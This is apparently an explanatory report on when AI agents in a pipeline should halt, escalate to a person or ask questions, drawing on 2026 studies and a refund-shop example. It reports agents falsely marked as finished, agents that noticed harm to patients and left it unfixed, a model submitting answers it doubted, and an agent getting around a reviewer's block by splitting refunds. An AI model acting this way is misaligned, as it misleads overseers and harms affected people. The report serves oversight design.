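The third design is closest to Toyota's andon cord. In *The Factory Must Grow (Part III)*, Hayashi describes building one for a group of coding agents. An agent that detects a possible threat to the whole system writes "halt" to a file and exits. The orchestrator reads the file, locks the workflow, and starts no new work in it until a person clears the lock. Agents used the signal several times in the first week, and Hayashi looked for the underlying cause each time. This is one developer's account, and it includes no data on how many faults the agents missed or whether their work improved.

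Hayashi prefers too many stops to too few, because a false alarm means a restart and about five minutes lost, while a missed fault can corrupt records and be hard to trace. That is reasonable for a developer who is watching the system anyway. In a shop with hundreds of claims a day, locking the whole workflow would delay every customer over a doubt about one set of chairs. The shop could use one signal to freeze a single claim and another to freeze the pipeline, for example if the intake agent starts misreading every letter. The lock also only prevents new work from starting, so stopping a payment already under way would need the other methods for interrupting a running stage.

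A shared signal still depends on an agent noticing the fault and reporting it. Before Hayashi added these safeguards, the orchestrator closed about a dozen tasks as finished although the agents had produced nothing. The orchestrator now checks whether any files changed, whatever the agent reports. A similar check for refunds could compare the refund amount with the price of the damaged items in the order. This check takes little compute and does not rely on a model's judgment.

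### When models choose to step in

The timing of an interruption matters, whichever agent makes it. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared the timing of language models and people in a simulated lesson. A small model played the student and worked through a problem. The teacher saw its reasoning 50 characters at a time, and at each point could wait or send one message.

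Fifty people and four language models played the teacher to a student working on 30 brain teasers. When they had to decide whether to step in while the student was still reasoning, the models did so 94% of the time and the people 74%. On average, the models stepped in after seeing 24% of the student's reasoning, and the people after 74%. On the six that the student would have solved without help, the models stepped in 72% of the time and the people 37%.

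Teo and colleagues also ran the models on 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. Of the messages the models sent, 25.5% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse. When the models saw the complete reasoning and knew whether the answer was correct before deciding whether to step in, they did so on 54% of problems instead of 90%, and only 1.2% of their messages did harm. A running pipeline can't tell an agent whether the answer is right, because nobody knows yet, but it can let the agent read a whole summary before deciding whether to object.

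People may also have waited for reasons that matter less in a pipeline. A good teacher lets a student struggle, but the shop has no reason to let the intake agent struggle with a letter. The number of unnecessary messages matters more, because every false stop delays a correct refund. Telling the models to step in only if truly necessary did not change the results much. The prompted listeners in the HANDRAISER tests also cut in too early, so prompting alone is probably not a good way to set the timing.

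### Whether agents in a team raise problems at all

Unlike the teachers in that experiment, who only had to watch, agents in a pipeline have their own tasks, and they often fail to speak up. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into parts, and each coder built one. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

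In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 95% of the cases in the test data would have cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

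The teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to weigh misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behavior when it works alone, or on a different task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies will behave.

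The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to do less about a problem because others could deal with it. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than the single agent. Across the five models, an agent discovered the harm in only 27% of team runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the recommender.

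Some agents that discovered a problem left it for someone else to fix, argued that it needed no fixing, or ignored it. Because agents in these teams stayed within their assigned tasks, nobody took responsibility for the overall result. Staying within a task is usually good behavior, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can cause new problems.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared the programs' safety scores before and after accounting for testing, discovery and fixing. On the sepsis task, accounting for these behaviors shrank the average gap between teams and single agents from 24.1 points to 3.9. On the recommender, the gap shrank only from 12.4 to 10.4, so something else must explain most of it. The researchers did not control which runs included testing or fixing, so even the sepsis result does not prove that these behaviors caused the difference.

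They then tried several changes to the team. One change made a coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Another had the manager write a safety document before dividing the work, setting out the safety requirements for everyone. A third let all nine agents exchange messages in a group chat. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the unchanged team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

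| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (may be chance) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Group chat | +12.5 (may be chance) | +4.3 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

On the sepsis task, the safety lead worked mainly by getting agents to test the program, discover harm and fix it. The document hardly changed how often they did this, but it probably made each coder more cautious. This may be why the lead and the document worked best together. Higher safety scores meant lower business scores because the two goals conflicted.

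Group chat gives agents a place to report problems, but someone still has to look for them. Its effect on scores varied widely by model and task. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and 16 with Opus 4.7, made almost no difference with Sonnet 4.6, and lowered the score by 3 points with Opus 4.6. On the recommender task, Sonnet 4.6 gained 9 points and Mythos Preview only 3.

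Two other changes are relevant to the design of a halt signal. In one, the researchers told every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. In the other, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager. Neither change reliably closed the gap, nor did having agents review one another's work. These results suggest that agents given a halt signal won't necessarily use it. It may well be necessary to make one agent responsible for testing the complete result and stopping the work if it fails.

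In the refund pipeline, that agent would compare the customer's letter with the final amount before the payment goes out. The experiment is only loosely comparable, because the coders worked on separate parts rather than in a chain, and the safety lead could fix the program as well as object to it.

Agents may also notice a problem and go along with it anyway. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that other models had agreed on a wrong answer. With two of these peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA questions fell from 100% to 43%. In some cases its reasoning contained the right answer but its reply did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not affected. The peers existed only in the prompt, so the effect may differ when agents exchange real messages.

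Newer models speak up reliably in some situations. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in small teams and scored each one only on tasks it could solve alone. The five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, reported misconduct in every test where a teammate falsified or hid a result and asked them to go along. They acted in only 73% of tests where the team needed something that was nobody's job. In larger teams, models approved more unsafe actions, and some misconduct went unreported because nobody had inspected the work thoroughly.

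One group of tests closely resembles a handoff in a pipeline. The model took over a task in which a weaker model had cheated or left a false record. To pass, it had to check the work, repair it and tell the team. The five leading models passed 64% to 98% of these tests. Wu and colleagues planted a serious fault in every case, whereas the assessment agent receives mostly correct summaries, with an occasional misread letter.

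## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

An agent that doubts a claim can settle it alone or escalate it. Escalating every claim leaves the supervisor with all the work, but if the agent never escalates, its mistakes go uncorrected. The choice should depend on how likely the agent is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how valuable the supervisor's time is.

### The cost rule

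DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this choice into a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right. If the agent escalates, the supervisor's review costs c_l. If the agent acts, a right decision costs nothing and a wrong one costs c_w, which is more than c_l. The agent is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalating is cheaper when

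c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

The right-hand side is the threshold. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below it.

Suppose a review costs the shop $5. If the assessment agent sets a wrong amount and the shop finds out before payment, redoing the claim costs $20, so the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. After payment, the same mistake costs $200, because the shop has to ask for the money back and may lose the customer. This raises the threshold to 1 − 5/200 = 0.975.

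An agent that is right 90% of the time should act on its own before payment, where its mistakes cost an average of $2 per claim, and hand the payment decision to a person, since mistakes there cost an average of $20 per claim. A single escalation threshold for the whole pipeline would be wrong for at least one stage.

The agent has to estimate p. If its estimate is too high by μ, it escalates only when p + μ is below the threshold, which is the same as lowering the threshold by μ. At the payment stage, an agent that overestimates p by 0.10 has an effective threshold of 0.875. It will send out a claim with p = 0.88 unreviewed, at an average cost of $24, when a review would have cost $5. Before payment, the same bias does little harm. The effective threshold there is 0.65, and an unreviewed claim with p = 0.66 costs an average of $6.80 instead of $5.

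An agent that underestimates its probability of being right by 0.10 would escalate every payment, because the true probability would have to reach 1.075 for it to proceed alone. Each needless escalation wastes only $5, so underconfidence is the safer error when a step can't be undone. However, the $5 doesn't include the effect of approval fatigue.

The rule would probably not have stopped the $480 refund for the chairs, because the assessment agent had no reason to doubt the summary.

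### How models escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions. In the main tests, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint about accuracy, for example that a simple statistical rule was right for 91% of applicants like this one. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

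All the models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates at a given accuracy differed widely. The accuracy at which a model would escalate half of its cases was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Two models would still have escalated more than half of their cases at 100% accuracy. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted the result. These differences are not mistakes in themselves, because nobody had told the models how to weigh the harm of an error against the burden of a review. But an organization that replaces one model with another may get a very different number of escalations, even if its instructions stay the same.

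The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan cases and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The method is indirect, since a model may escalate for reasons other than doubt about its accuracy.

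The researchers got better results when they both told the model that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation and let it reason longer before answering. That cost ratio gives the same 0.75 threshold as the refund example before payment. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the cost rule.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
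| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

With longer reasoning alone, Qwen3.5-9B made better predictions but also escalated less, so the gain disappeared.

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. For example, at 80% accuracy and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.8, so the model should act. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, including those on the film data, which was not in its training set.

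Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. After training, the model could apply the rule but not judge its own accuracy. A shop could supply the missing number by checking a sample of past claims and telling the agent how often its assessments of broken furniture had been right.

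Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, has improved noticeably in recent leading models. Their ability to distinguish tasks they will solve from tasks they won't has not improved consistently. The cost rule requires both. For example, an agent that reports 80% confidence on every claim and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it would escalate none of them at a threshold of 0.75 and all of them at 0.975.

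### Deciding while the work is under way

An agent that works through many steps can also stop and escalate partway, when it begins to look likely to fail, rather than after it has made its decision. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when it should. In Shaikh's design, a small model hands the task to a stronger model, but the same calculation can be used for handing it to a human supervisor.

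The small model keeps a running estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be right. It starts from its usual success rate and updates after each step by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of success by how much more common the new evidence is in successful runs than in failed ones. Suppose the model usually succeeds 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If it then shows a pattern of hesitation that is three times as common in failed runs, the odds drop to 0.5 to 1, or a 33% chance of success. The system learns the multiplier for each kind of evidence from past runs with known outcomes.

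If the only choice is between escalating now and finishing alone, the model should escalate when its estimate falls below

q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L.

Here q is the chance that the stronger model gets the answer right, γ is the cost of escalating, L is the cost of an error, κ is the cost of each further step, and T − t is the number of steps left. This reduces to the cost rule at the last step if the stronger model is never wrong. q matters for human supervisors too. If the shop's supervisor decides correctly only 95% of the time, the threshold at the payment stage falls from 0.975 to 0.925, because escalating helps less when the supervisor may also be wrong.

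This formula leaves out the option of taking one more step and then deciding. An assessment agent that is unsure how many chairs broke should look at the customer's photo before it interrupts anyone, if looking takes almost no effort and may settle the question. In Shaikh's simulation, the formula escalated 62% of tasks at the first step. Shaikh also worked backwards from the last step to compute a schedule that takes the value of waiting into account. This schedule escalated 40% of tasks in all, compared with 68% for the formula. It also had a lower cost and was more accurate (96.0% compared with 93.4%).

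Waiting is worthwhile only while the task can still be saved. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that timely escalation is more valuable when early errors can't be reversed, and that a warning is useful only while recovery is still possible. In the refund pipeline, the assessment agent has time to look at one more document, but the payment agent has to resolve any uncertainty before it sends the money.

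Shaikh also tried a simpler version on 257 short programming tasks, with a fixed threshold and a small and a larger version of the same coding model. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone, and the larger one solved 80.9%. When the small model could escalate partway, it handed over 37% of the tasks, on average after 29% of its answer, and together they solved 74.7%. They generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone, because it abandoned many failing answers early. The saving in money would be smaller, since each token from the larger model costs more. Waiting for the small model to finish before deciding whether to escalate took about 40% more tokens for the same accuracy.

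Stopping early means relying on a less accurate estimate of whether an answer will succeed. The running estimate separated future successes from failures no better than chance at the start of an answer, but by the end it ranked a success above a failure 76% of the time. The larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model got wrong, so escalating those 43 to it would not have helped.

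Errors in the running estimate limit how well this approach works. Shaikh proves that, with the formula's threshold, the average extra cost per decision is at most L times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. If an error costs $200 and the average gap is 0.05, the extra cost averages at most $10 per claim. The most costly cases are those where the model is wrong but its output shows no sign of uncertainty. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing runs in the simulation look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and escalations fell from 47% of tasks to 37%. A drop in escalations, like a drop in interrupts, is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

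### When the supervisor has a queue

The cost rule treats each review as a separate $5. A supervisor with ten claims waiting can't take an eleventh on the same terms, because every later claim will have to wait longer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this delay to the cost of a review. The threshold becomes

1 − M/c_e

where c_e is the cost of an error, and M is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the delay it causes. M grows with the queue, so the threshold falls and the agent should keep more decisions to itself.

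If the delay from an escalation costs $4 on a busy afternoon, M rises from $5 to $9. The threshold for a $20 error drops from 0.75 to 0.55, but for a $200 error it drops only from 0.975 to 0.955. A busy supervisor should therefore see far fewer of the low-stakes decisions but almost as many of the payments. When the queue is full, the system Saketos and colleagues model accepts the agent's answer whatever the risk. For payments, the shop would do better to hold the claim until the supervisor has time.

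The agent's accuracy is unknown at first, and the system can estimate it only from the supervisor's reviews. When the agent acts alone, nobody checks its answer, so the answer can't improve the estimate. Suppose the supervisor reviews the agent's answers on the first three claims with a photo and finds them all right. A system that relies on those reviews alone will put the agent's accuracy on such claims at 100%, stop escalating them, and never detect an error on the fourth.

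The researchers' method, KL-PBD, avoids the trap by using a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. Over a planned run of 100,000 claims, the estimate is about 1% after three right answers out of three, and about 87% after 100 out of 100. If reviews never had to queue, a type of claim would need about 550 right answers in a row to pass the 0.975 threshold. The supervisor therefore checks many claims at the start and fewer later.

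Saketos and colleagues tested the method in simulations built from two small models' answers to mathematics and medical exam questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the system used the share of matching answers as a sign of confidence. Disagreement between different agents can serve as a similar sign. More agreement usually meant higher accuracy on the mathematics questions, but it was a poor guide on the medical ones, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. A system that took agreement at face value did well on mathematics, but on the medical questions it fell short of the best possible policy by 20 to 65 times as much as a less cautious variant of KL-PBD, which did best in every test.

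The simulated experts were always right, and the system was given the penalties for errors and delays in advance. A real organization has to guess how often its experts are right and how large those penalties are. It can still use the main idea, which is to keep sending the supervisor some claims that look safe, so that the agent's record on them stays up to date.

### Noticing that something is missing

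An agent can also ask the supervisor for a fact and then make the decision itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* calls this clarification and treats it as separate from handing the decision over. Asking is worthwhile when the expected value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. To make that comparison, the agent must first notice that it lacks information.

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice gaps in their tasks. They took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could mostly solve, and planted three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in all. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact was missing. For example, one database question asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining how quick. In 36%, the request had several reasonable meanings, and in 22%, two instructions contradicted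 each other. The agent could not guess or look up the answers. The models they used for checking solved no more than 5% of the tasks without help.

Most gaps became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of them when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. If this holds for refunds, checking each claim when it arrives would miss most of what the later agents need to know, so every stage needs its own way to ask.

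The agents could ask a simulated human questions. Another language model compared each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question was about one of them, the agent received the exact answer. Otherwise it received "irrelevant question".

Elfeki and colleagues scored the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1, which combines two shares:

- *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that were aimed at a real gap.
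- *Recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about.

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts, and 4% to 24% when they had to judge for themselves whether to ask. The table gives the results for each kind of task.

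| Model | Database: all facts given | Database: must ask | Database: gaps found | Coding: all facts given | Coding: must ask | Coding: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 35.8% |

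Ask-F1 ranged from 18.8% to 62.0% on the database tasks and from 28.2% to 41.6% on the coding tasks. The researchers suggest that the models did worse on coding because they know many common programming habits and fall back on them instead of asking.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

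The fall in solved tasks looks worse than the share of gaps the models missed because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent with a 62% chance of finding each gap will find all four in a typical task only about 15% of the time. Every task also had at least three gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often these agents would interrupt a supervisor about a task with no gaps, as most claims in the refund pipeline probably are.

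Elfeki and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. A question aimed at a gap earned 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. At the end of each attempt, the model earned up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. On 30 new tasks of each kind, the trained model asked better questions, found more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask.

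Counting only the points for single questions, asking raises the agent's expected score whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. The final bonus lowers that threshold further. A team with a busy supervisor would want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions, since training an agent to ask can also make it ask too often.

### Later results, and real people's answers

The first tests ran all the models in the same research software. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) repeated them with products that programmers use, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With their default settings, the agents rarely asked questions, and some products discouraged questions once the agent had started writing code.

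Detailed instructions about when and how to ask, together with a new tool for asking, raised the share of tasks solved from 7% to 53% for Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code. Codex responded to strong wording, such as a warning that it would fail if it did not ask, and went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7. Claude Code improved most when the instructions forbade it to infer missing answers from the existing code. An instruction that works for one agent may therefore do little for another. The warning about failure suits a test in which every task lacks information, but it could prompt many needless questions about refund claims that are already complete.

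Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 now solves 79.7% of the tasks when it has to judge whether to ask, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These scores are within the range that earlier models reached when given all the facts. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test or the software, because Claude Opus 4.6 now scores 38.3%, well above its result in the original paper, and the page gives no explanation. Developers may also have trained on the 200 public tasks. But GPT-5.3 Codex still scores about 4%, so most of the improvement at the top is probably real. The choice of model still matters a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3% and Mistral Large 4 only 35.3%.

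The simulated human in HiL-Bench is more helpful than a real one. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people answer agents' questions about planning tasks such as assigning nurses to shifts. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Zhou then made the simulated user reply more like people do and tested four leading models with it. When facts were missing, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans could not work, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start.

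The agents were also not very good at choosing what to ask. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that made no difference. The supervisor of the refund pipeline may likewise answer "yes, the chairs arrived damaged" when the agent needs to know how many. A question that names the decision, such as "Did one chair break or all four? The refund is $120 or $480", makes such an answer less likely.

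### Sending the objection back to the agent first

Even a justified objection doesn't always need to go to the supervisor. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, uses a second, smaller model to review an agent's risky actions before they run. Fixed rules and a sandbox, a closed-off area where commands can do little damage, cover most actions. The reviewing model judges the rest by what the user asked for and how much harm a mistake would do, and it is stricter when the potential harm is greater. It can open files before deciding, because whether a command to run a program is dangerous depends on what the program contains.

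When the reviewing model blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation instead of prompting the user. The agent can often find a safer way to do the same thing, and the user hears about the block only if that fails. In the refund pipeline, a reviewer could return the $480 payment to the assessment agent with a note that the letter mentions one broken chair, and the agent could correct the amount without involving the supervisor.

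According to Cursor's early figures, the reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of actions blocked. The figures for chats and actions can't be compared directly, because one chat may contain many actions. Cursor doesn't report how many harmful actions the reviewer let through, and a low interruption rate could also result from missing them.

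Returning the objection to the agent is risky because the explanation can help it get around the block, for instance by splitting a refund that is over the limit into smaller ones. The shop would need a limit on each customer's total refunds and a rule that a second objection to the same claim goes to the supervisor.

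## Disagreement between agents as a reason to escalate

An agent can be confident and wrong, so checking its confidence won't catch every mistake. The shop can also look for mistakes by giving the same claim to several agents and comparing their answers. If the answers differ, either some agents are wrong or the shop's rules don't settle the claim, and both are possible reasons to involve the supervisor.

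### Counting votes

Vote entropy measures how evenly the agents' answers are split. If p is the share of agents that gave a particular answer, then

vote entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the answers given. Suppose five assessment agents consider a customer who reported a broken chair 33 days after delivery, although the shop's limit is 30. Three refuse the refund and two approve it, so the vote entropy is

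−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits.

Vote entropy would be 0 if all five agents agreed and 0.722 bits if one dissented. Its maximum is 1 bit with two possible answers and rises as more answers are possible. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) therefore divides vote entropy by its maximum to give a score between 0 and 1. In that paper, several versions of a classifier judged each example, and a person was asked to label the examples on which they disagreed.

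A three-to-two split always has a vote entropy of 0.971, whether the agents are divided between $118 and $120 or between $120 and $480. Vote entropy also doesn't reflect how sure each agent is. If all five approve a refund but each is only 55% confident, the vote entropy is zero.

Most importantly for escalation, a vote count doesn't show why the agents disagree. Another document might settle the claim if they relied on different evidence, but if they weighed the same facts differently, someone has to decide what matters more.

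### Comparing the agents' reasons

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to tell these cases apart with a method called Reasoning Trace Divergence Analysis (RTDA). They designed it for content moderation, where agents decide whether to keep or remove a comment. It has four steps:

1. Five copies of one model judge the comment independently. Each copy's prompt stresses a different perspective: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.
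2. Each agent writes down how it interprets the comment, which considerations matter and how it weighs them, and then gives its decision.
3. Another model converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. RTDA calculates the similarity of all ten pairs of explanations and takes the average, which is close to 1 if the explanations are nearly the same.
4. The agents count as agreeing if at least 0.80 of them (four out of five) reach the same decision. Their reasons count as similar if the average similarity is at least 0.72.

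The researchers fixed the 0.80 threshold in advance and chose 0.72 because it gave the best results on a separate set of 200 comments. Together, the two thresholds produce four states. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes the default actions in the table.

| State | Reasons | Decisions | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | Accept the decision |
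| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | Accept the decision and keep the different explanations |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Split | Escalate |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Split | Look for more context or hold another round of discussion |

If two refund claims each split the agents three to two, the most common decision on each has 0.60 of the votes. That is below the 0.80 threshold, so RTDA would count both as disagreements.

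- **The late report.** The average similarity is 0.81, above the 0.72 threshold. All five agents mention that the customer missed the deadline by three days and that the parcel spent a week at the wrong address. Three give more weight to the deadline and two to the delivery problem. This is convergent disagreement, so the supervisor should decide.
- **The scratched chair.** The average similarity is 0.58. Three agents refuse because the scratches in the photo look like ordinary wear, and two approve because the customer wrote that the driver dropped the box. This is divergent disagreement, so the pipeline should first look for more evidence, such as the driver's delivery report.

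Other rules can override these defaults. A case goes to a person if the risk is high or the law requires it, even if the agents agree. If the risk is low and a review is expensive, the system can accept the majority decision despite a split. The cost threshold for a single agent follows the same logic.

Wawer and Chudziak tested RTDA on 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset that keeps each human annotator's ratings. They treated the quarter of comments on which annotators disagreed most as the ones to escalate. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random comment from this group above a random comment from the rest, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

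| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Vote entropy | 0.66 |
| Similarity of reasons alone | 0.68 |
| RTDA | 0.72 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.73 |

The supervised classifier learned from 200 comments labeled with how much the annotators had disagreed. RTDA did almost as well without such examples, but its advantage over vote entropy is modest. It also depends on the agents having different perspectives. When all five had the same prompt, RTDA did no better than similarity alone. Results were similar when Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3 replaced GPT-5.4-Nano as the shared model.

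The default rules most readily accept agreement for similar reasons, but the results suggest it may be less reassuring than agreement for different reasons. On a scale from 0 to 1, annotators' average disagreement was 0.59 when the agents agreed for similar reasons and 0.34 when they agreed for different reasons. It was 0.81 for convergent disagreement and 0.73 for divergent disagreement. Only 41 comments were in the group where agents agreed for similar reasons, but the order was the same in an earlier test on 600 comments.

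The workload could also be a problem. In the earlier test, escalating by category caught 84.5% of the most disputed comments, but about 60% of the comments it flagged were not among the most disputed.

RTDA targeted disagreement among human annotators rather than errors by the agents. A disputed comment may have no right answer, but a refund has a correct amount, such as the $120 the shop owes a customer with one broken chair. The test therefore doesn't show that RTDA can find wrong refunds. All five agents also used the same model, so they probably tended to make the same mistakes.

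Agents that give similar explanations may still have reached their decisions in different ways, because a model's written justification may have little to do with how it decided. Convergent disagreement may also reflect missing context rather than a conflict of values. In one case, agents disagreed about a comment that accused an unnamed group of destroying everything. They may have weighed free expression and harm differently, but they also lacked the surrounding conversation, which might have settled the matter.

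### Letting the agents settle it first

Agents can resolve some disagreements themselves, for instance by rereading the customer's letter. *SCALE* (2025) presents a system in which agents try to resolve disagreements before relying on a person. Two GPT-4o agents play social scientists who sort texts into categories using a shared set of rules. They first label 20 texts independently. Where their labels differ, they exchange explanations for up to three rounds and can change their answers. They can also revise the rules afterwards.

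Across seven tasks, discussion raised agreement by an average of 41.1% and accuracy by 15.4%. In one case, two agents labeled a social media post from someone asking for help finding a replacement for their boyfriend's recalled phone. One agent chose negative and the other neutral. After three rounds of discussion, both chose neutral, which was correct.

Discussion resolved only 21.7% of the agents' initial disagreements, and on two of the datasets, agreement rose by less than 3%. In one unresolved case, the agents disagreed on whether a comment mourning a performer showed moderate or high emotional support.

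Human help improved the results further. On four tasks, the agents' accuracy was between 63% and 91% when they worked alone, and between 77% and 97% when they had to obey an expert who could intervene in both the discussion and the revision of the rules. Each task had only 40 to 100 texts. Social scientists had also produced the reference labels, so an expert's help was likely to bring the agents' labels closer to theirs.

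SIGMA focuses the discussion on a specific point of conflict. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling*, have up to three agents answer a question independently. If all the answers match, SIGMA returns the first one without further checks. Otherwise it does the following:

1. A model compares each pair of responses and labels their relation as support, contradiction or uncertain.
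2. SIGMA checks one doubtful relation again. It gives priority to different answers, uncertain labels and inconsistent triangles, such as A supporting B and B supporting C while A contradicts C.
3. It groups compatible responses and picks one to represent each group.
4. The representative of the smaller group challenges a specific claim or calculation in the other's response, and states what evidence would change its own answer. The other representative replies and keeps or revises its answer.
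5. A judging model reads the representatives' original responses, quotations from the other responses and the exchange, and then chooses an answer. SIGMA doesn't give it the number of agents in each group as a reason to prefer an answer.

SIGMA averaged 89.37% on six benchmarks, slightly more than the best alternative (88.53%). A single model without special prompting averaged 83.95%. In one example, SIGMA reached the right answer even though two of the three agents had started with the same wrong one. But the exchange between agents also turned some right answers wrong. The results are also limited to questions whose answers the researchers could check.

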